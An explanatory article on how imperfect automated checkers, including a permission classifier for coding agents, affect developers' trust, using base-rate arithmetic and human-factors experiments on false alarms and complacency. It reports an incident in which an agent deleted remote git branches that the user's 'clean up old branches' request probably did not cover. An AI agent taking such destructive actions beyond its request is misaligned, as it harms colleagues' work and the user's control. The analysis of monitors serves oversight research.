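# How imperfect automated checkers shape human trust in AI coding agents

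## What checks a coding agent's work, and how can the checks be wrong?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks described in ordinary language. Its language model works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands on the developer's machine, and using the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 agent users.

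People can check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes while working, such as running commands, opening files or contacting other computers. A developer can inspect the code as a diff, which lists every line that changed. But some harmful actions don't show up in the diff. For example, a command can delete data, and opening the wrong file can expose a password.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from Anthropic's internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the system most software teams use to record versions of their code, a branch is a line of work that develops separately from the main version. Developers have local branches on their own machines, and the team shares remote branches on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them.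 The user may well have meant only the local ones. No line of code changed, so even a careful reviewer who read the whole diff would have found nothing wrong.

Developers who carefully review generated code do not seem to review their agents' actions much more carefully than other developers do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did. These figures are self-reported, and actual behaviour may differ.

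### The checkers, in the order the work meets them

A checker is any automated test, analyzer, AI reviewer or classifier that evaluates an agent's code or actions. The first checks happen before the agent runs a command.

Permission rules are the simplest check. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow a command, forbid it or make the agent ask first, and the software compares the text of each command with those rules. However, the text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions* calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a pattern meant to cover downloads from GitHub fails to match if the address starts with "https" instead of "http", or if the command contains an extra space. A rule against reading a certain file also does not stop a script that opens the file itself. In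 the branch case, git deletes remote branches through a variant of "git push", the command developers regularly use to upload their work. Whatever the user requested, a rule that allows every push also allows the deletion, and a rule that asks about every push interrupts the developer at each routine upload.

A permission classifier, a second AI model that judges an agent's actions in place of a person, does take account of it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic would begin making one the default in August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but generally not what those commands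 returned, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot sway its verdict directly. For the branches, it would receive the request and the deletion command but not the list of branches the agent had just looked up, so it could not use that list to check whose branches they were or when anyone had last worked on them. The default rules do block the deletion of resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which covers this case in general terms.

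Code goes through a different set of checks, which the agent often runs itself, reading the errors and trying again. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's grammar. A type checker, often part of the compiler, verifies that each operation suits the values it works on. *Static Program Analysis*, a set of university course materials by Møller and Schwartzbach, gives typical rules for a small teaching language: arithmetic works only on integers, and a program may call only functions. These checks are fast and cover every line, but they don't test whether the program does what it is meant to do, so a function that subtracts a tax it should have added still passes.

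Static analyzers look for faults in code without running it. They trace the paths that execution might take, which can include paths nobody has ever tried. They flag, for example, places where the program could use a value that does not exist, or where a database could run text typed by a stranger as a command. They usually have no information about the live system's data and settings, or about what its owner wanted.

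Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They show how the code behaves, but only in the situations that a person or the agent thought to include. Many people don't use automated tests. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program with AI help. In 52.8% of the accounts, the writer described running the generated code to see whether it worked. Writers mentioned automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%.

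AI reviewers are language models that read a proposed change and comment on it. Products such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot code review are already used in industry, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). Unlike a compiler, an AI reviewer can compare code with a written description of what the code should do, but it may not run the code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark built from defects in real projects, tested two open review set-ups, neither of which ran the code, and one commercial product. The best systems caught about a third of the known defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over inspection from people, but acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change where a human reviewer would typically admit to being unsure. It also warns that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may miss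 the same problems.

The human is the last check, and may also have been answering permission prompts (requests to approve a single action) from the start. Only the user knows first-hand what "old branches" meant. A person can also open any file and question any step, but has limited time and understanding. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Permission prompts can also be hard to judge. A command that deletes branches by pattern does not list the branches it will match, so a user can read the whole command and still not know what it will delete.

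### Why every checker makes mistakes

A checker can raise a false alarm, by flagging something harmless, or commit a miss, by passing something harmful. The same request and command, word for word, can lead to either error, depending on what the user meant. If the user meant only the local branches, a checker that lets the remote deletion run has committed a miss, and colleagues may lose work unless somebody still has a copy. If the user did mean the remote branches, and all of them were finished and already merged into the main version, a checker that blocks the deletion has raised a false alarm.

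People can disagree about the labels. The instructions for Anthropic's classifier treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the block is correct in both cases because the user never named the remote branches, but the second user would probably still call it a false alarm. Any published error rate therefore depends partly on who decided which cases were harmful.

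People also learn about the two errors differently. A false alarm interrupts someone, who can often see at once that nothing was wrong, whereas a miss goes unnoticed and may be discovered weeks later when a colleague looks for a branch. A developer may therefore judge a checker mostly by its alarms, even though these are little guide to what it misses. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, so anyone who judged it by its comments alone would think fairly well of it, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

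Better engineering can reduce both errors, but for code there is a mathematical limit. No checker can always tell whether running a program would ever delete a shared branch. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P ever finishes. A programmer could write a second program that runs P in a sealed environment, where P can delete nothing, and then deletes a shared branch if P finishes. Checking the second program for branch deletion would then reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

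Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once, so it still allows a proof that one particular program is safe, and a checker that errs in only one direction. An analyzer that flags everything it cannot prove harmless will miss no problems of the kind it looks for, but it will raise false alarms. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that static analysis can, with the right approximations, cover all possible executions and give guarantees. Strict type checkers work this way, and will reject a program for a type error in code that never runs. An analyzer that flags only what it can prove harmful will raise no false alarms but will miss some problems. Many practical tools accept some errors of both kinds so that they can run faster and produce fewer complaints.

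Tests can only sample a program's possible inputs, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical ones. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Tests can also raise false alarms, for instance when a developer changes a feature on purpose and an old test still checks for the previous behaviour.

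The obstacle is different for actions, because whether the agent may delete those branches depends on what the user meant, and that may not be clear from a short request. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting shared history, but had misjudged whether the user's request covered it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change), which doesn't mention overwriting history. A stronger model might interpret such requests better. But when a request is truly ambiguous, the only sure remedy is to ask the user, and every question takes some of the attention that the checker was supposed to save.

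### Trust that matches the checker

The terms for how people rely on imperfect machines come from human factors, the study of how people work with technology. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or overreliance on it, from disuse, or neglect and underuse. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because the trade-off between false alarms and misses is set without considering the base rate, which is how common the condition being detected is.

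*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an "agent", which may be a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when they face uncertainty and have something to lose. They treated reliance as a behaviour, which doesn't always match trust. For example, a developer in a hurry may approve a command without trusting it at all.

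Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can actually do. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of behaviour, as reliance that matches the system's actual reliability. Behaviour is easier to study with coding agents because logs record what people approved, not how they felt about it. Over-reliance means trusting a checker or an agent more than its accuracy warrants, as when a developer accepts a change only because a limited set of tests passed. Disuse means ignoring or switching off a checker that would have helped. It can lead directly to over-reliance, as when a developer turns off permission prompts after too many needless ones and then relies on the agent alone.

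Lee and See also asked how closely people's trust is tied to a particular function of a system. A passing test suite justifies some confidence in the code it exercises, but none about what happened to the branches. Some evidence suggests that people's confidence is only loosely related to the checks they perform. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected, the writers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with how they had evaluated the code. It was more closely associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Each account covers one remembered episode, so the finding provides little evidence about whether the confidence was misplaced.

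Adding a classifier can weaken oversight if it leads people to check less. In a hypothetical example, a developer reads every command and stops 90 of every 100 harmful ones, and a classifier stops 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, only two of the 100 get past both. But if the developer stops reading because of the classifier, 20 get through, up from 10 before it was added. If the developer had been stopping only 10, the same classifier would reduce the number getting through from 90 to 20, even if the developer stopped reading entirely. With the same classifier, the result depends on how well the person was checking before and how much they keep checking.

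## How far should an alarm, or a silence, be believed?

How closely a developer should keep checking depends on how likely a flagged action is to be dangerous and how likely a passed one is to be harmless. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the permission classifier in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. To work out from these rates how likely a blocked command is to be dangerous, a developer also needs the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

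### The four possible outcomes

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. We have to assume a rate because Anthropic's data can't be used to measure it. The false-positive figure comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The miss figure comes from 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic collected because an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so their number doesn't show how common such actions are. At the assumed rate, 100,000 actions would divide as follows.

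| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 (hits) | 17 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 (false alarms) | 99,500 (correct passes) | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

The rows describe the checker. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, 400 out of 99,900. Its recall is the share of dangerous cases it flags, 83 out of 100, and its miss rate is the remaining 17%. These rates stay the same when dangerous actions become rarer, as long as those actions are no harder to recognise.

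The columns show how often each verdict is right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 83 out of 483, or about 17%. (It matches the miss rate only by coincidence.) Negative predictive value is the share of passes that are right, 99,500 out of 99,517, or 99.98%.

Writers on static analysis often use "false-positive rate" to mean the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, the classifier's rate would be 83%, not 0.4%. Other fields have the same problem. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a paper on weather forecasting, define the "false alarm rate" as the share of warnings with no event after them, and admit that the term is unfortunate. To interpret such a figure safely, a reader needs to know whether the false alarms were divided by all the harmless cases or by all the alarms.

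Even a strictly defined false-positive rate can mislead, because it applies to each action and an agent takes many. If false alarms were independent, a session in which the classifier checked 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one needless block.

### Why rare dangers make poor alarms

Bayes' theorem gives precision directly from the rates. With P for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

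precision = (P × R) / (P × R + (1 − P) × F)

The top line is the share of all actions that are both dangerous and flagged. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and flagged, which makes it the share of all actions that set off an alarm. For the classifier this is 0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.003996), or 17%. The matching formula for a pass is:

negative predictive value = ((1 − P) × (1 − F)) / ((1 − P) × (1 − F) + P × (1 − R))

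Changing only the assumed base rate changes the precision enormously.

| Assumed base rate | Hits per 100,000 actions | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% | 99.83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% | 99.998% |

The same classifier, working equally well for two users, would be right in two out of three alarms for one user and in one out of fifty for the other, whose agent seldom did anything dangerous.

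People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The imagined site had a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if recall fell to 70%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson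 concluded that the limiting factor was the ability to suppress false alarms. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Car designers face the same difficulty. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that most warnings from a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate can still be false, because collisions are so rare. A better sensor helps, but how often a warning is right also depends on how often cars are about to crash.

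Laboratory experiments can hide the problem because researchers make dangerous cases more common so that they have enough to study. In an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 40% of the items participants inspected were defective. The better of two automated aids caught 87% of the defects and wrongly flagged 13% of the good items, which gave it a precision of 82%. If only 1 item in 1,000 had been defective, the same aid's precision would have been below 1%.

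Rarity has the opposite effect on silence, making it look more reliable than it is. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in the negative predictive value, which stays close to 100% whatever the detection rate. He is right about the probability, but the value is high mostly because dangerous actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a "classifier" that allowed everything would have a negative predictive value of 99.9%. Comparing the danger before and after the check is more informative. A pass from Anthropic's classifier reduces the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,900, a real improvement but much less impressive than "99.98% right" suggests.

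### When to act on an alarm and when to rely on silence

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. He developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means taking no precautions while the system is silent or reports that all is well. A developer who stops to examine a blocked command is complying, and one who doesn't read the commands that the classifier allows is relying on it.

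According to Meyer's analysis, as summarised in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), compliance should depend on precision and not on negative predictive value, and the reverse should be true of reliance. Somebody who has just received an alarm knows that the checker was not silent, so the accuracy of its silences has no bearing on what to do next, and the same reasoning applies to the accuracy of alarms when the checker is silent. People do not always follow this norm. Participants in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues relied on the all-clear signal only when the alarms were also highly precise.

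Under the norm, a rational user's compliance with alarms depends mostly on the false-positive rate, and their reliance on silence depends mostly on the miss rate. Halving the classifier's false-positive rate would raise its precision from 17% to 29% and barely change its negative predictive value. Halving its miss rate would halve the danger that remains after a pass, but would raise precision only to 19%.

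How precise an alarm needs to be depends on how long it takes to examine an action and how long it would take to repair the harm. Suppose that examining an action takes one minute and always reveals any danger. Examining it is worthwhile if the chance of danger, multiplied by the repair time, is more than a minute. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, an action the classifier flags is worth examining when the harm would take more than about six minutes to repair, even though five out of six alarms are false. An action the classifier passes is worth examining only if the repair would take more than about 98 hours, compared with about 17 hours if there were no classifier.

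If a harmful action would typically destroy a week's work, the developer should therefore read every action when there is no classifier, but only the blocked ones when there is. If the agent could wipe out a company's customer records, the developer should keep reading everything, even if 99.98% of the actions the classifier passes are safe. People don't seem to weigh warnings this way by instinct. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) found, in a laboratory experiment, only a weak correlation between what people would pay for a warning signal and the value of its information.

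A person who examines the action has their own evidence and should combine it with the checker's verdict. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through a case in which a person and an aid are equally good at detecting an event, and missing it is twice as bad as a false alarm. Without the aid, the person should report an event if what they see is at least half as likely when there is an event as when there is none. After an alarm, about a quarter as likely is enough. After silence, it should be at least about 1.4 times as likely. The ratio between the last two standards should depend only on the aid's error rates, not on the person's skill or how bad each kind of error is.

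Adding an automated aid to a person's judgment may improve detection only a little, even if the two are combined ideally. Meyer and Kuchar measure detection ability by d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for pure guessing and rises as dangerous and harmless cases become easier to tell apart. A person who scores 1 can reach about 1.3 with an aid that also scores 1. With an aid that scores 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, hardly better than the person alone, and with an aid that scores 2, it reaches 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. The pair can even do worse than whichever of them is better alone, if the person trusts a weak aid too much or overrules a strong one too often.

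These are upper limits, because they assume that the person and the aid have independent information. A developer and a classifier that both read the same command may well be misled by the same thing.

### Where to set the threshold

A designer can usually make a checker flag more or less. Many checkers compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm above a chosen threshold. With an AI classifier, changing the instructions can have a similar effect. Fewer misses generally mean more false alarms unless the checker also gets better at telling the cases apart. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) simulated four alarms with different thresholds but the same d′, a measure of how well an alarm distinguishes events from other cases. The alarm with the lowest threshold caught 91% of events and gave a false alarm in 15% of the other cases. The one with the highest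 threshold caught 67% of events and gave a false alarm in 3% of the other cases.

Signal detection theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, gives the best threshold. The checker should flag an action when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of flagging it. By Bayes' theorem, that happens when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one, where:

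β = ((1 − P) / P) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The harm of a false alarm is measured relative to a correct pass, and the harm of a miss relative to a hit. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold β is about 1, and the checker should flag anything that looks even slightly more like a dangerous action than a harmless one. If only 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, β rises to about 10. The threshold should be stricter when dangerous actions are rarer and looser when misses are more harmful.

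Designers of safety systems often accept many false alarms because a miss can do much more harm. Roulston and Smith illustrate this with Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who cried wolf. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a response costs $60 and an attack costs $600. The boy should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might be false.

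Anthropic's classifier has two stages. By Anthropic's figures, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the filter alone would let through about 7 dangerous actions in every 100,000 actions instead of 17, but false alarms would rise from 400 to about 8,500 and precision would fall to 1%. Using the filter alone would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm, or about 77 times as much if 1 action in 100 is dangerous. A false alarm in this system does fairly little harm, since the agent usually finds another approach after one retry.

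The formula for β leaves out any effect of the threshold on the person who receives the alarms. A developer who had to review every block could stop 83 dangerous actions by examining all 483 alarms from the two-stage classifier. The filter alone would produce nearly 8,600 alarms, 93 of them real, and the developer would have to examine at least 89% of these properly to stop as many. If the extra alarms led the developer to examine a smaller share properly, the filter alone would give less protection despite being more sensitive. Axelsson similarly expected security staff to learn to ignore a detector with low precision, even if they had time to investigate every alarm, but knew of no experiments on the question in intrusion detection.

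Roulston and Smith built the effect into a mathematical model. In its simplest version, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it. If a forecaster warns only at 70% or above, for example, 70% of people act. When acting costs very little compared with the possible loss, the standard calculation is that it is best to warn at almost any probability, but in the model the best threshold is about 58%. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

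In a more general version of the model, raising the warning threshold above the standard level cut expected costs by more than half in the best case, when confident forecasts were fairly common and people were only moderately intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and people were highly intolerant, the saving was below 5%, because people ignored nearly every warning the forecaster could honestly give. Roulston and Smith assumed how false alarms affect compliance rather than measuring it, and described the relation as poorly understood.

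## What do false alarms and misses do to people in experiments?

Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have measured in the laboratory how readily people stop heeding warnings, something Roulston and Smith had to assume. In a typical experiment, people work with an imperfect alarm while a second task competes for their attention. The experimenters decide which alarms are false, so they can set the alarm's precision and count every wrong response to it.

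### One kind of error at a time

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place. They also watched a gauge and pressed a key if its reading left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The reading left the range in half of the 80 trials.

One group had no help with the gauge, and another had a perfect aid, which gave a spoken alert whenever the gauge left its range. The other two groups had aids that were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. One aid's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The table shows how well they could tell failures from normal readings (d′), their average time to report a failure, and the share of alarms they acted on.

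| Aid | d′ | Seconds to report a failure | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 | 96% | – |
| 60% reliable, false alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 | 93% | 35% |
| 60% reliable, misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 | 100% | – |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid. They still acted on most true alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they looked at the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid did, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Their overall detection did not differ significantly from that of students working alone.

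Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses had reduced only reliance. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded and given the joystick their full attention. But their tracking suffered even before any alarm sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and 98 and 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. (The text gives 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, yet describes the perfect aid as the better of the two, so these labels are probably swapped.)

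The difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, and each group had only eight students. The design may also have exaggerated the effect of false alarms on reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so its users could expect one within seconds and had good reason to check the gauge beforehand. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that such preparation should have made responses faster, when in fact they were slower.

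They also suggested that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more readily than misses. Someone who keeps seeing an aid make mistakes may decide that it is unreliable both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's gaze as they flew simulated drones with similar aids. A miss-prone aid drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, while a false-alarm-prone aid made them slower to look at the gauges after an alert. Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms in that study also made people spend more time looking at the gauges overall, which again suggests that false alarms reduced reliance on the aid.

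Trust may explain only part of how people respond to false alarms and misses. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment in which differences in trust helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance. The same analysis favoured the conclusion that trust did not help explain the effect of misses on reliance. People may watch a miss-prone system because they know it misses things, regardless of how much they trust it.

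### Both kinds of error together

Most real checkers produce both false alarms and misses. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, with two seconds for each grid. In some blocks of trials, a red or green light first indicated whether the 3 was there. For two of the four groups, the light was right 90% of the time when it indicated that the 3 was absent (its negative predictive value). When it indicated that the 3 was present, it was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other (its precision). For the remaining two groups, precision was 90%, and the negative predictive value was 75% for one and 95% for the other.

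The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each light shifted a student's readiness to report the digit, compared with blocks that had no lights. Students relied on the green light when the red light's precision was 95%, but at 75% the green light had no measurable effect on them, even though it was right 90% of the time in both cases. Compliance with the red light did not detectably depend on the green light's accuracy. With 15 students in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected.

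The students in this experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right, and both lights were equally visible, so a simple difference in how noticeable the errors were cannot explain the result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. If so, anything that lowers their opinion of a system could make them stop relying on its all-clear.

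The students would have scored higher by always following the lights. In the last block, those with the less accurate lights reached a d′ of 1.46, hardly more than the 1.41 they had reached without lights in the block before. Always following the lights would have given them 1.93. Those with the more accurate lights reached 2.39, but could have reached 3.03 the same way.

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found the same under-use with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's performance. But people used the 96% aid very inefficiently, while they used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, because an aid close to guessing deserves little weight. Trusting a checker too little may therefore waste more of its benefit when the checker is good.

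### Is there a minimum reliability?

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 data points from earlier experiments. They estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid.

In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) tested this threshold more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' radar displays. From 12 studies, they estimated the threshold at 65%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They could not establish a threshold for precision because they found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped.

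*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* reports an experiment with alarms that were right between 69% and 94% of the time and erred by missing events. All of the alarms improved people's monitoring compared with having no alarm. However, people with the least reliable alarm had to work harder to divide their attention, and did relatively worse on another task.

Whether an aid meets the threshold also depends heavily on which cases are counted. "Reliability" here means the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that an aid judges correctly. Rein and colleagues found that the tool's reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none of them.

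A checker for rare dangers will nearly always pass such a test. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000, Anthropic's classifier is right about roughly 99.6% of actions, and a checker that never blocked anything would score higher. The 70% figure comes largely from tasks where the events were common, so it does little to show whether a checker for rare dangers is good enough.

### Crying wolf

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four experiments with 256 participants. Each participant played a chemical plant operator, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the product. The system flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones throughout. The researchers varied its precision,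 the share of alarms that were correct, from 10% to 90% by changing how common bad containers were.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When precision was 70% or 90%, 16 of 21 participants acted on nearly every alarm. When it was 50% or lower, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and only three acted on nearly all of them.

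Acting on some alarms and not others resembles probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. This gives worse results than always making the more likely choice, though it feels like a compromise. If 30% of alarms are true and a person can't tell which, ignoring all of them is right 70% of the time, while acting on a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The people who mixed their responses tended to act on more alarms than matching would require.

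The people who ignored nearly every alarm were therefore behaving rationally, because the experiment penalised a miss and a false alarm equally. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for the arithmetic. The same behaviour would be reckless if a miss could destroy a company's data. Manzey and colleagues recommended giving operators strict orders to act on every alarm when misses are much more serious than false alarms and operators can't check whether an alarm is real.

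In the second experiment, participants could check any container by opening a menu and inspecting an image, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most people checked nearly every one, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. When 90% of alarms were true, people more often acted without checking. As a result, they made the right decision after only 87% of alarms, compared with 98% when most alarms were false.

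This checking took time from other work. In the groups where precision was 50% or lower, participants completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment reduced checking only slightly.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to manage the plant's coolant. When precision was 10%, they ignored far more alarms than before, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When precision was 70%, they acted on most alarms without checking. A developer who supervises several agents while doing other work may resemble these participants more than those who had time to check.

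### Checking too little

Complacency is the opposite problem, in which people monitor a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is a related tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own search for evidence. It leads people to overlook problems that the aid doesn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow advice that is wrong (errors of commission). The students in Dixon's experiment made errors of commission when they accepted false alarms that they could have checked against the gauge.

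In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices, and training or instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

People can become less watchful within minutes. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 ten-second trials with a simulated drone. The students steered with a joystick and could switch to a second display to search four photographs for a human figure. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was right in 70% of its "danger" announcements and 84% of its "safe" ones. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of "danger" announcements that students accepted without looking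 at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. For "safe" announcements, the share rose from 44% to 65%.

By the end, 20 of the 41 students almost never checked when the aid reported no threat, although it missed about a third of the threats. Their steering had improved a lot, and their detection scores had hardly changed. This was a reasonable trade-off under the scoring, since steering was worth up to ten points in each trial and detection only five. Averages don't show how widely the students differed, though. In the last quarter, 16 students accepted nearly every alarm without checking it, while 15 accepted almost none without checking.

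Relying on an aid helps only as long as the aid is usually right. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tall tree, which does more damage if it falls. Automation improves performance while it works, but when it fails, it can leave people worse off because they have stopped keeping track of what it does.

Even people who keep looking may overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that this effect largely vanished when people could correct a hasty answer. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in a more realistic luggage search, even when people could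 correct their answers.

These studies didn't test whether the effect extends to reading commands. If it does, a checker would make it worse for anyone who reviews the actions it passes, because dangerous actions are even rarer among those. At the same assumed base rate, about 1 in 6 of the actions that Anthropic's classifier blocks would be dangerous, which is well within the range where people in the luggage studies found most targets.

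### Are false alarms really worse than misses?

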